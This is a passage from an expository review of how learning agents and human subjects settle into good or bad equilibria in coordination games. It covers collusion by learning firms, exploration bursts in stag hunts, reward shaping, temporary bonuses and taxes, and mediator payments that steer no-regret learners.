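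When the game repeats and firms remember recent rounds, they can sustain the lower output. Suppose each firm produces 3 units, and after any deviation both produce 4 for two rounds before returning to 3. Cheating raises a firm's profit by 2 now and lowers it by 2 in each of the next two rounds. With perfect monitoring, cheating is unprofitable if firms value next round's profit at more than about 62% of this round's.

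Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium. But under the exploration rule above, a lowest profit of 16 leads to more exploration than a lowest profit of 18, so the learners spend their time at the collusive equilibrium even though no one has told them to maximise joint profit.

Wang and Wu use punishments like these to prove the general version. If firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe one another accurately enough, there are learning settings for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. In these outcomes, every firm earns more than the lowest competitive profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level that equal outputs allow, which in the example is the monopoly level.

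Longer memory can't reduce the lowest value that the process selects, as long as the learning settings stay the same. Firms with a longer memory can always copy an equilibrium that needs less, by ignoring the oldest round. (Strictly, this holds for the profits firms expect given their beliefs. Actual profits could fall slightly, by an amount that depends on how much error the belief test tolerates.)

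Wang and Wu call this result "inevitable", but that applies to suitably chosen settings, not to every learning firm. The method is also hard to scale. Two firms that each choose outputs from 0 to 12 and remember two rounds face 28,561 full histories, and each firm needs a belief and a policy for every one. Wang and Wu also assume that firms can restart the game repeatedly to collect data on its opening rounds. So the theorem shows that an exploration rule can select collusion, but it doesn't directly explain the collusion others have observed in simulated pricing algorithms.

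### Risk aversion and the tipping point

A learner's attitude to risk can shift the tipping point. In the stag hunt experiment from *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, two agents move around a 9-by-9 grid, collect resources and then meet to determine their payoffs. Each gets 4 if both choose stag. An agent that chooses hare gets 2 whatever its partner does, and one that chooses stag alone gets nothing.

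A risk-neutral agent facing those payoffs prefers stag when its partner chooses stag more than half the time. At exactly half the two actions pay the same on average, so by the averages alone neither is risk-dominant, and a little risk aversion is enough to tip the balance. One common measure, entropic risk, replaces the average payoff with

−(1/c) ln E[exp(−c × payoff)],

where E stands for the average and a larger c means more aversion to risk. Under this measure stag is worth more than the safe 2 only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/(1 + e^(−2c)). The tipping point is 0.5 when c is close to zero, 0.73 when c is 0.5 and 0.88 when c is 1.

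In the experiment, a higher risk parameter τ means less risk aversion, the opposite of its meaning in the paper's formula for entropic risk. Agents with τ at 0.5 or above reached the stag outcome, and those with τ at 0.05 or below settled on hare.

The experimenters then made the partner take a fixed action with some probability during testing. Agents that had learned to hunt hares kept most of their returns, while those that had learned to hunt stag lost much of theirs. The payoff for hunting hare doesn't depend on the partner, which almost guarantees this result, but the result does show why risk aversion and noisy partners both favor hunting hare. The experiment is weaker evidence about independent learners, because its algorithm computes a joint solution from every agent's estimated values.

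### A burst of exploration

Persistent noise works through rare coincidences. A temporary rise in exploration can work much faster, by changing what learners do on average. Leonardos and Piliouras analysed this with smooth Q-learning, using the same payoffs as the running stag hunt in one of their experiments. If x and y are the two hunters' probabilities of hunting stag, and the first hunter explores at rate δ, then with time scaled suitably

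dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2.5y − 1.5 − δ ln(x/(1 − x))].

The term with 2.5y − 1.5 is the replicator term, and the term with δ pulls toward an even mix, more strongly as x approaches 0 or 1. The second hunter follows the same equation with x and y swapped and its own exploration rate.

The hunters come to rest where each plays a softmax reply to the other's actual probabilities. Such a point is a quantal response equilibrium. When δ is zero for both, the stag and hare equilibria are at 100% and 0% stag, with the tipping point between them at 60%. Solving the equation for higher rates shows how the three points move:

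| Exploration rate δ (both hunters) | Stag equilibrium | Tipping point | Hare equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 62% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 67% | 0.25% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | none | none | 2.7% |

As exploration rises, the stag equilibrium moves down and the tipping point moves up. They meet at about 82% when δ reaches roughly 0.363, and beyond that neither exists (a saddle-node bifurcation). A pair that was hunting stag then moves to the only remaining equilibrium, which is close to hare.

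When exploration falls again, the stag equilibrium reappears, but the pair is no longer near it. The hare equilibrium exists at every exploration rate, so the pair follows it down to 0% stag. A second burst of exploration doesn't help, because it only raises the hunters' probability of hunting stag toward 50%, and the tipping point is at 60% or above. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the two sets of equilibria are disconnected in this game, so changes in exploration can't move the pair from the hare side to the stag side.

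A burst of exploration by one hunter can move both from stag to hare, even if the other hunter never explores. Both begin close to 100% stag. While the partner hunts stag, the explorer's payoff is 1 higher from stag than from hare, so the explorer settles at a stag probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/δ)). This probability falls to 0.6 when δ is about 2.47. With any more exploration, the partner does better by hunting hares and begins to switch. That makes stag less attractive to the explorer, whose stag probability drops further (to about 35%, if δ is 2.5). By the time the burst ends, the partner is hunting hares, and the explorer's best reply is to hunt hares too. A burst that is strong enough can still fail if it ends before the partner has moved far enough.

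Ordinary training schedules can have this effect without anyone planning it. Learners often start by playing almost at random and explore less as they improve. Against a nearly random partner, the risk-dominant action looks better, so learners in the running example lean toward hare when exploration fades. In stag hunt experiments by Leonardos and Piliouras, learners ended up at hare from every starting point tried, both when exploration started high and declined and when it rose and then fell.

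How much the players lose this way depends on the payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras construct a family of games in which the loss has no upper limit. In one of these games, both players earn 100 at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse one. A player who leaves the better equilibrium alone still gets 99, and a player who tries for it alone gets 0. The tipping point is 2/3, and a large enough burst of exploration moves a pair from 100 each to 2 each. Raising the payoff for trying alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the tipping point to 1/3, and a burst then moves a pair from 2 each to 100 each. In both games the burst leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the worse one in the first game and the better one in the second.

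### When the players disagree

In the battle of the sexes, a burst of exploration no longer pushes the learners in a predictable direction. Ana does better with A when Bo plays A more than 40% of the time, and Bo does better with A when Ana plays it more than two thirds of the time. If both played A half the time, Ana would therefore do better with A and Bo with B.

A player who explores alone can only move the pair away from their own favourite equilibrium. Suppose both are playing A, Ana's favourite, and only Bo explores. However strong his exploration, he still plays A at least half the time, so Ana stays with A and he returns to it afterwards. If only Ana explores and her δ rises above about 2.16, her probability of playing A falls below two thirds. Bo then moves to B, and she eventually follows. If they start at B, Bo's favourite, only Bo's exploration can move them to A, and his δ must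 be above about 4.9.

In smooth Q-learning, if both players explore heavily, the one who stops first tends to get their favourite match, because the other is still choosing between the options almost evenly and leaves them free to pick. Under Yang and Wu's rule, by contrast, exploring more helped Ana. That rule ties exploration to payoffs, so Ana keeps disturbing outcomes that leave her with little, whereas exploration in smooth Q-learning follows a set schedule regardless of payoffs.

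Leonardos and Piliouras show in an experiment that the timing of exploration can affect which equilibrium learners reach. They kept one player's exploration schedule fixed and varied the other's. The pair reached one equilibrium when the second player's exploration rose and then fell, and a different one when it started high and then declined. In this game, the equilibria at different exploration rates form a single connected surface, so learners that have left one convention may return to it or continue to the other.

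In larger games, the outcome can also depend on how much one player explores. In a two-player game with ten actions each, Leonardos and Piliouras started learners near each of the 100 possible action pairs. With a strong burst of exploration from both players, every run ended at the best equilibrium, worth 10. When one player explored less, every run ended at an outcome worth about 9.56, including runs that had started next to the best equilibrium.

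This model is deterministic. Learners update their value estimates many times between policy changes, 1,000 times in the two-action experiments, and the equations follow the averages. A pair hunting stag with a low, constant exploration rate therefore continues indefinitely, whereas in the population of 20 even rare mistakes would eventually end stag hunting. The proof that smooth Q-learning converges covers weighted potential games, in which one shared function tracks every player's gain from changing action, up to a scale factor for each player. These include all two-player, two-action coordination games, which are the only games covered by the classification into connected and disconnected equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras found that behaviour outside potential games depended so heavily on how they divided time into steps that they left out the plots.

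## Temporary bonuses, taxes and reward shaping

Exploration noise usually pushes learners toward the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the designer prefers another one. A bonus lets the designer choose the direction. In the running stag hunt example, a bonus of b lowers the tipping point to 0.6 − 0.4b, so a bonus of 0.5 moves it from 0.6 to 0.4.

Suppose half of a large population hunts stag. Without a bonus, the population would move to hare. With a bonus of 0.5, the share of stag hunters, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2.5x − 1). This rate is positive at x = 0.5, and the share passes 0.6 after about 1.1 units of time. If the bonus ends at 1.2 units, the share is 61% and continues to rise past 99%. If the bonus ends at 1.0 units, the share is only 58.6%. Stag hunting then declines, and about eight units later fewer than 1% still do it.

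The size of the bonus affects the total cost in a less obvious way:

| Bonus | Tipping point during the bonus | Time to get from 50% to 60% stag | Total cost per hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | never | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The larger bonuses cost less in total because they end sooner. A bonus of 0.3 only just overcomes the pull toward hare, so the designer has to keep paying it for a long time. Even a huge bonus would cost about 0.22 per hunter from this starting point. A designer who isn't sure where the tipping point is should err toward paying for too long, because extra rounds cost a little more but stopping early wastes everything already spent.

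A fee of 0.5 on hare hunting would steer the population in the same way, because the replicator equation depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. The designer collects money instead of spending it, though the hunters are worse off while the fee lasts. These figures assume the designer knows how the learners update. Guaranteeing the outcome for any no-regret learner requires a different kind of payment scheme.

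For a Q-learner, the bonus still has some effect after it ends, because the stag estimate still includes it. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest reward, about half of the bonus remains in the estimate after six or seven more stag hunts. A temporary bonus therefore works a little like a change in the learner's starting estimates, and for one family of bonuses the two are exactly equivalent.

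### Shaping that preserves the equilibria

Designers mostly use reward shaping to speed up learning. An agent that is rewarded only for scoring a goal may take a long time to work out which earlier moves helped, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. These extra rewards can unintentionally change what the agent learns to do. Potential-based shaping avoids this by later deducting any extra reward it gives.

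The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for any state that ends the game. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent puts on a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 1 beside the stag and 0 everywhere else. A hunter who steps up to the stag earns an extra 0.9. Walking away on the next step costs 1, and so does catching the stag, which ends the hunt. Discounted by one step, that cost is 0.9, so it cancels the earlier reward. Over a whole game, the discounted extra rewards always add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does.

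Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that when several players act in a game with changing states, the game has the same Nash equilibria with this form of shaping as without it, even if each player has a different potential function. This holds because shaping lowers a player's value for every joint action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the player's comparison between actions doesn't change. Devlin and Kudenko published the same guarantee while that paper was under review. Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a shaping reward without this form can change the equilibria of some game.

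Keeping the same set of equilibria doesn't determine which one learners reach. Lu and colleagues cite Wiewiora (2003), who showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as a particular choice of initial estimates. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward, and another doesn't but starts with every estimate in state s higher by Φ(s). When the second learner moves from s to s′, its higher estimate for s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the update and its higher estimate for s subtracts Φ(s). The net change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is exactly the shaping reward, so both learners make the same corrections and rank the actions in every state the same way.

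Since initial estimates can decide which basin of attraction learners start in, this kind of shaping can steer them. For example, in a version of the stag hunt, each hunter might first walk to the forest for stag or to the field for hares, then receive a reward when the hunt ends. If γ is 1 for simplicity and the forest has a potential of 0.5, a hunter gains 0.5 on entering the forest and loses it when the hunt ends. A new Q-learner immediately adds the 0.5 to its estimate for choosing the forest, but needs several hunts to learn about the later loss, so it overestimates the forest at first. If both hunters do this, their early stag hunts may carry them past the tipping point, making stag the better choice by the time their estimates are correct.

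A badly chosen potential could just as easily lead the learners to hunt hare. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) note in *Coordinating the Crowd* that potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee a more efficient equilibrium.

A newer method has the same limitation. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a network to produce shaping rewards that rank whole episodes in the same order as the original reward. The paper proves that, in deterministic settings, this preserves each agent's best replies and therefore the Nash equilibria. But when a partner's behaviour is random, preserving the order of outcomes may not preserve the best replies. In the stag hunt, raising a lone stag hunter's payoff from 0 to 1.4 leaves the four outcomes in the same order and keeps both stag-stag and hare-hare as equilibria, but it lowers the tipping point from 0.6 to about 0.09.

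Abboud and Gal tested their method on agents finding paths across a grid. It helped most when rewards were rare. When the agents explored too little, though, they could fall into repetitive cycles that the learned reward reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

### Tolls and flat taxes

Other incentives are meant to change the equilibria. In a method by Mguni and colleagues, a designer adds a payment or charge to each agent's reward, simulates the behavior that self-interested agents settle into, and adjusts the incentive until the result is as good as possible for its cost. They applied the method to a simulation with 2,000 agents and to traffic in part of London, where the charge works as a toll. If drivers spread out only because of the toll, it has to stay, because that traffic pattern isn't an equilibrium without it.

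A temporary tax can have a lasting effect if the original game already has a better equilibrium. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) proposes hysteresis mechanisms, which change a parameter temporarily to move a system permanently to a better equilibrium. It also finds that flat taxes can raise welfare by destabilising inefficient equilibria, even though the taxes make agents less "rational".

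A flat tax can have this effect even though it takes the same share of every payoff and never changes which action has the higher payoff. The tax shrinks the differences between payoffs, and small differences have less influence on a learner that explores. For the smooth Q-learners of the previous section, a flat tax at rate t has the same effect as raising the exploration rate from δ to δ/(1 − t).

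A temporary tax works like a temporary increase in exploration, and usually favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In one of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, two players earn 100 each at the better equilibrium, which is risk-dominant, and 2 each at the worse one. If both players explore at a rate of 0.1, a flat tax of 40% removes the worse equilibrium. The players move to the better one and stay there after the tax ends.

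In the stag hunt example, a temporary tax has the opposite effect. If both hunters explore at a rate of 0.25 and are hunting stag, a flat tax above about 31% removes the stag equilibrium. They switch to hare, and repealing the tax doesn't bring them back. A fee on hare hunting alone would avoid this, but the designer would have to tell the two kinds of hunting apart.

Yang and colleagues apply their approach to a game of tumour metabolism as well, to design cancer treatments. They also describe control mechanisms that bring a system to states better than its best equilibrium. These states aren't equilibria of the original system, so they should last only as long as the control does.

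### Gifts between learners

All of these methods need someone outside the game who can change the rewards. A common way to do this is to give every agent the sum of all the agents' payoffs. In the stag hunt example, two stag hunters would then receive 6 each, two hare hunters 3 each, and a mismatched pair 2 each, which lowers the tipping point to 0.2.

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) sought a similar effect with agents that remain selfish. In their stag hunt, agents that hunt together receive a reward of 2 each, and an agent that forages always receives 1. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. In each round, an agent can also give 10 of its own reward to its partner.

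In a single-round game, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 10 whatever the partner does. No agent therefore gives anything at a Nash equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues prove that the gifting option neither adds nor removes pure-strategy equilibria. When they started two agents with a preference for giving, the agents stopped giving during training and ended up hunting together, so nobody had to withdraw the intervention.

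They trained independent deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate action values, in 1,024 runs for each setting. This is how often both learned to hunt:

| Payoff for hunting alone | Tipping point | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped most where hunting alone was riskiest. With a payoff of −2, gifting seems to have hurt slightly, though a difference that small could be chance. The gains were smaller in larger groups. In the −6 version, success rose from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four. Even with gifting, most runs in every version of the stag hunt ended at the worse equilibrium.

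Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. This can't be the full explanation in a single-round game. A gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so it adds the same amount to the payoffs for hunting and foraging, and the tipping point doesn't change.

For the policy-gradient learners in the theoretical analysis, part of the effect could come from the learning rule. While an agent is still giving away 10 in many rounds, its average payoff is low. Hunting and foraging without a gift both do better than that average, and the rule strengthens each partly in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it. The rule can therefore push an agent that starts out hunting slightly more than it forages toward hunting, even when foraging has the higher payoff. Deep Q-learners update differently, so their results need another explanation. Their success rates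 with gifting are close to 20% in all three versions, which suggests that the gifts made the agents less sensitive to risk in general.

In a ten-round version of the game, gifting raised the success rate from 0% to 19.7%. In this version, each agent sees its partner's last action, so gifts can become part of a strategy, and the proof that gifting adds no equilibria no longer applies.

### Raising and then cutting a bonus for people

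Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested temporary bonuses on people who had already settled into a bad equilibrium. Subjects played thirty rounds in fixed groups of four, called firms. In each round, everyone chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the firm.

At every bonus rate B in the experiment, it is an equilibrium for all four members of a firm to choose the same effort, at any of the five levels. If everyone is choosing 0, one person who raises their effort to 10 loses 50 unless all three others follow. Doing so raises that person's expected earnings only if the chance that all three follow is above 5/B. If the others decide independently, each has to follow with a probability of at least 94% when B is 6, 85% when it is 8, 79% when it is 10 and 71% when it is 14.

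The bonus rate, B, was 6 for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms. For the next ten rounds, the rate rose to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms and stayed at 6 in the rest. The subjects didn't know how long the new rate would last beyond those rounds.

By round 20, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of the 48 firms with a higher bonus, while the average among the other firms had barely changed. Of the 38 firms that started from 0 and got a higher bonus, 15 had all four members at full effort and 11 were still stuck.

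Larger bonuses didn't work better. Among firms that started from 0, 7 of the 24 with a bonus rate of 14 reached full effort, compared with 8 of the 14 with a rate of 8 or 10. The number of people who raised their effort in the first round of the new bonus mattered more. In firms where one person raised their effort by at least 20 in that round, the lowest effort averaged 15.6 by round 20. In firms where all four did so, it averaged 30.

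For the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus rate in some of the firms that had been at 14. Where they cut it to 10, the average lowest effort rose further. Where they cut it back to 6, effort fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Eight of the ten firms in that group had been above 0 before the cut. Two continued at full effort, and in the other six someone reduced their effort immediately. Two of those six recovered because the others in the firm held steady, and four settled at a lower level.

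Half of the firms that had gains to lose kept them after the bonus was removed completely. That makes the bonus a worthwhile intervention, but the published abstract's claim that lower incentives "have little effect on behavior" is too strong. The sample is small, and ten rounds are too few to detect a slow decline.

Raising the bonus later may be less effective. Firms that spent twenty rounds at a rate of 6 before moving to 14 improved somewhat less than firms that spent ten, though the statistical evidence is weak.

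### The same cost, approached from above and below

In Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, the effort cost changed gradually instead of in one jump. Groups of four played sixty rounds, and each person chose high or low effort. With an effort cost of c, the payoffs in dollars were:

| | All others choose high | Someone else chooses low |
|---|---|---|
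| Choose high | 6(1 − c) | 1.5 − 6c |
| Choose low | 1.5(1 − c) | 1.5(1 − c) |

When the cost c is between 0 and 1, everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both equilibria. High effort is always better when c is below 0, and low effort is always better when c is above 1. For sixteen groups, the cost started at −0.05, rose to 1.05 and then came back down. For another sixteen, it started at 1.05, fell to −0.05 and then rose again.

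Every group therefore faced a cost of 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time. The payoffs were identical on both occasions, but the share of rounds in which all four group members chose high effort was very different:

| Groups' starting cost | First time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 56% |
| High | 13% | 69% |

For groups that started with a high cost, temporarily lowering the cost raised success from 13% to 69% at the same payoffs. This is strong evidence that the sequence of costs affected the outcome, because the experimenter set the sequence.

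The evidence that a group's past success causes its later success is weaker, because groups that reach a good equilibrium may have had bolder members from the start. The economist Al-Ubaydli addressed this problem by assigning precedents at random. He found that precedent still matters, but less than naturally occurring histories suggest, partly because people differ in their attitudes to risk.

Romero predicted the pattern with quantal response equilibria, which Leonardos and Piliouras also used for exploration, by assuming that players stay near their current equilibrium until it disappears. If N players respond to payoffs with strength λ, hysteresis appears when λ is above

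(N/(N − 1))^N / (6 − 1.5).

Under this formula, hysteresis should appear with four players when responsiveness is above about 0.70. Responsiveness is the inverse of the exploration rate, so this means an exploration rate below about 1.4. Larger groups should show hysteresis at lower responsiveness.

### Where people and simulated learners agree

A temporary change in payoffs can have a lasting effect on both people and simulated learners. In Romero's experiment and in the simulated stag hunts, the outcome depends on both the current payoffs and how they reached that level. Coordination also gets harder for both people and simulated learners as the group grows, at least when everyone has to take part.

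The clearest disagreement is about how a group escapes a bad equilibrium. Brandts and Cooper fitted a learning model to the rounds before the bonus increase, then ran 1,000 simulations at each bonus rate. The simulated players learn from what they earned and from what other choices would have earned, and a few think one round ahead. Simulated effort rose slightly in the first round of the higher bonus, but most of the gain was gone one round later, and effort eventually fell below its level before the increase.

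The model's failure makes sense given the tipping points. Even at the highest bonus, each of the other three has to follow with a probability of 71%, which is unlikely in a firm where nearly everyone chooses 0. The real subjects still raised their effort because many of them responded to what others were trying to do. Those who chose 0 in the first round of the higher bonus averaged 14.2 in the next round, compared with only 2.6 for the simulated players who chose 0.

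Brandts and Cooper think the bonus worked mainly as a public signal that it was time to change together, which would explain why its size mattered so little. An independent learner can't use a bonus this way because all it gets is a different reward, so the bonus has to be large enough and last long enough to carry it over the tipping point.

Groups also returned to high effort more often than the hysteresis model predicts. In Romero's low-start groups, the cost rose above 1, where high effort is never worthwhile. The model predicts that these groups would drop to low effort and stay there when the cost came back down to 0.5. Instead, they achieved high effort in 56% of those rounds, compared with 13% for groups that came down to the same cost without having succeeded before. Their earlier success seems to have left them with a convention they could return to, even after a period when the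 payoffs made it impossible to sustain.

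## Payments that shrink toward zero

A bonus for hunting stag goes to every stag hunter, including those who would have hunted stag anyway, so a conditional promise can be much cheaper. Suppose a mediator, someone outside the game who can see what the hunters do and pay them for it, promises 1.5 to anyone who hunts stag while their partner hunts hare. Stag and hare now both give a hunter 1.5 if the partner hunts hare, and stag still gives 3 rather than 2 if the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than hunting hare and sometimes better. If both hunters choose stag for that reason, the mediator pays nothing.

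Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, worked out the price of such promises in general. They assume that players avoid dominated strategies, that the mediator can see the actions chosen, and that the players trust the mediator to pay. If U_i is player i's payoff, z the outcome the mediator wants and z_−i the others' part in it, the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σ max [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)],

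where the sum runs over the players and the maximum over each player's actions x_i. Each term is the most that one player could gain by leaving z alone. At a Nash equilibrium every term is zero, so the promise costs nothing, and no other outcome is free. To have one hunter chase the stag while the other hunts hare, for example, the mediator would have to pay 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 in every round.

Promises that cost the mediator nothing when agents comply can still encourage collusion. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a provider, each gets half as much. To separate them, the mediator promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. Fast is then dominant for the first agent and slow for the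 second. But if the two collude and both choose fast, they collect 16 in total, compared with 10 for complying. Promises of 1 and 4 would also have worked, and the agents couldn't have gained by colluding, since sharing a provider would bring them at most 8 in total.

### Adding a small bonus

Weak dominance isn't quite enough to ensure that learners switch to stag. With the promise of 1.5 in place, two hunters who both hunt hare could keep doing so forever without regret, because switching to stag would earn either of them the same 1.5.

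*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) breaks the tie with a small bonus α for playing the target action. Its mediator aims to shrink both the average payment per round and the directness gap to zero. The directness gap measures how far the outcomes played differ, on average, from the target equilibrium. The mediator knows the game, but all it knows about how the players learn is that each player's total regret after T rounds is at most R(T), which grows more slowly than T.

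With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and all players moving at once, player i receives

p_i = d_i × (α + 1 − Π d_j),

where d_j is 1 if player j plays the target action and 0 otherwise, and the product runs over everyone except i. A player who complies gets α if all the others comply too, and 1 + α if someone doesn't. A player who doesn't comply gets nothing.

The target action now earns at least α more than any alternative, whatever the other players do. A learner that plays something else in a share δ of the rounds therefore has average regret of at least αδ. Since regret is limited, δ must be small. With ε = 4nR(T)/T for n players (the 4 allows for the wider range of rewards with payments included), the players' shares add up to at most ε/α. The average payment is then at most α for the bonus plus ε/α to compensate for other players' deviations. The directness gap is at most 2ε/α.

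A large α brings the players into line sooner but costs more in every round in which they comply. Setting α to √ε keeps both quantities below 2√ε. Many standard algorithms have regret that grows like √T, which makes both bounds shrink as T to the power −1/4. For two players with regret of exactly √T, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Bonus α | Bound on average payment and on the gap | Bound on total paid to each player |
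|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

The gap counts each off-target round twice, once for the missing target and once for what happened instead, so 0.18 means that at most 9% of the million rounds are off target. These are worst-case figures, and real learners may do much better. The bound shrinks slowly, though, and would take about 100 billion rounds to reach 0.01.

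### Why the total has to keep growing

The average payment shrinks, but the total in the last column keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because no fixed total budget can steer every group of no-regret learners.

The proof constructs stubborn players for a game with two conventions. They follow the unwanted convention whenever the mediator's offers leave it an equilibrium, and otherwise choose actions that collect more than 1/2 in payments that round. A mediator with a budget of B can make such payments in fewer than 2B rounds. Apart from those rounds and a fixed opening period, the players follow the unwanted convention, and their regret stays within the proof's limit of 2√T.

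The finite bonus in the previous section could move a population to stag permanently because the mediator knew that the learners followed the replicator equation, which rules out a return to hare once the share of stag hunters has passed the tipping point. Here the mediator knows only that the learners' regret is limited, and that constrains only the average. Two hunters could hunt stag for a thousand rounds while the bonus lasts, then both switch to hare in the same round and stay there. Neither would have any regret, because always hunting hare would have earned each of them less before the switch, and always hunting stag would have earned them less after it.

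Such a coordinated return to hare is odd behavior for an algorithm. Two hunters using multiplicative weights, for example, would keep hunting stag if the bonus had lasted long enough. The endless small payments are best seen as insurance against learners the mediator knows almost nothing about.

### When the mediator sees only the moves

In a game with several moves, a player's strategy includes what the player would do in situations that never come up. If the mediator can see these full strategies, it can steer the players with payments that stay below a constant limit in every round, and the bounds again shrink as T to the power −1/4. Zhang and colleagues show that if the mediator sees only the moves played, any constant limit is too low for some games.

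Their counterexample is a stag hunt for n players. The game starts in one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of them, one for each player, that player chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare or 0 for stag. In the remaining case, the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the game ends and everyone gets 0. Players can't tell which case they are in when they choose.

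Suppose everyone currently chooses hare. The mediator could reward stag when a player chooses alone, but those payments would continue after everyone had moved to stag. The mediator could otherwise pay only in the group case, when a player goes first and picks stag and the next picks hare, which happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). Choosing hare is worth 1/2 with probability 1/(n + 1), so the payment must exceed n/2 to outweigh it. That is 1.5 for three players and 50 for a hundred.

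The limit on payments therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, T. Zhang and colleagues' scheme for this setting pays everyone a small α if all have followed the target strategy. If someone hasn't, it pays a large amount P to each player who has. P grows as T to the power 1/8, while the bound on the average payment shrinks as T to the power −1/8, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. For a game with nine possible endings and regret of √T, the bound drops below the game's highest payoff only after about 110 billion rounds. The theorem shows that steering is possible, but not how large the payments would be in practice.

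### Mixed equilibria and advice

Payments alone can't bring learners to every equilibrium. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and lose 1 if they don't. The mediator wants each to pick at random with equal probability. Random play might be best for the group if a third person loses 10 whenever the two match. But the two players can go on matching. To stop them, the mediator would have to raise at least one player's payoff from a mismatch by 2 or more, and it could never let those payments shrink toward zero.

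Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the mediator flip a coin for each player and privately advise them what to play. Following the advice is then a single definite strategy, so the earlier payment schemes apply to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already used private recommendations this way. They showed that a promise of payment can implement any correlated equilibrium for free. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of recommendations that each player does best to follow as long as the others follow theirs.

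### Steering in practice

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues steered learners with much smaller payments than the theory requires. They tested versions of four games, including three-player Kuhn poker (a very small poker game) and a ridesharing game in which two drivers race to reach passengers. The learners used CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for games with hidden information. The mediator computed the best equilibrium in advance and began paying the learners after ten unpaid rounds.

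In most cases, a fixed P of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Raising P made this faster but increased the payments. The mediator also adjusted α according to how far they still were from the target.

In another experiment, learners using multiplicative weights played a two-player stag hunt from four starting points. Three of the four runs ended at the worse equilibrium without payments, but the learners moved to the better one when they received payments that shrank as they complied. None of these learners tried to exploit the mediator, though the proofs allow for players who do. The experiments are therefore good evidence about ordinary algorithms but little evidence about the worst case.

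### When the mediator doesn't know the payoffs

So far the mediator has known what every outcome is worth to the players. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator knows the rules of the game and its own objective, but sees only how each round ends.

The mediator learns the payoffs by making offers. Suppose two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.6 each, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing and the partner gets 0.7. To find out how much worse stag is than hare against a hare hunter, the mediator pays one player to keep hunting hare and offers the second a supplement for hunting stag. At 0.25 the second player still mostly hunts hare, and at 0.75 it mostly hunts stag, so the difference lies roughly between those values (it is 0.6). The mediator then tries two offers inside this narrower range. Each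 pair of tests shrinks the range by at least 7/32 of its width, and 16 pairs are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.01.

The algorithm spends about T^(3/4) of its T rounds on such tests, or roughly 32,000 out of a million. In the rest, it recommends actions and pays players for following them, while a separate calculation improves the recommendations. The directness gap and the shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium both shrink as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8). Zhang and colleagues could already compute the best equilibrium while steering toward it, but in games with several moves their method required seeing players' full strategies. They left open the case where only the moves are visible, which Yorulmaz and Başar solve under one extra assumption.

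That assumption is demanding. The mediator labels each round with a context, and the players must learn separately and have low regret in each one. An ordinary learner that pools all its experience wouldn't satisfy it, since what it learned during the tests would affect its behaviour during steering. The prescribed payments are also large. For two players and a million rounds, the bonus for joint compliance is 0.18, but the compensation when the other player disobeys is about 90, in a game where nobody can otherwise earn more than 1.

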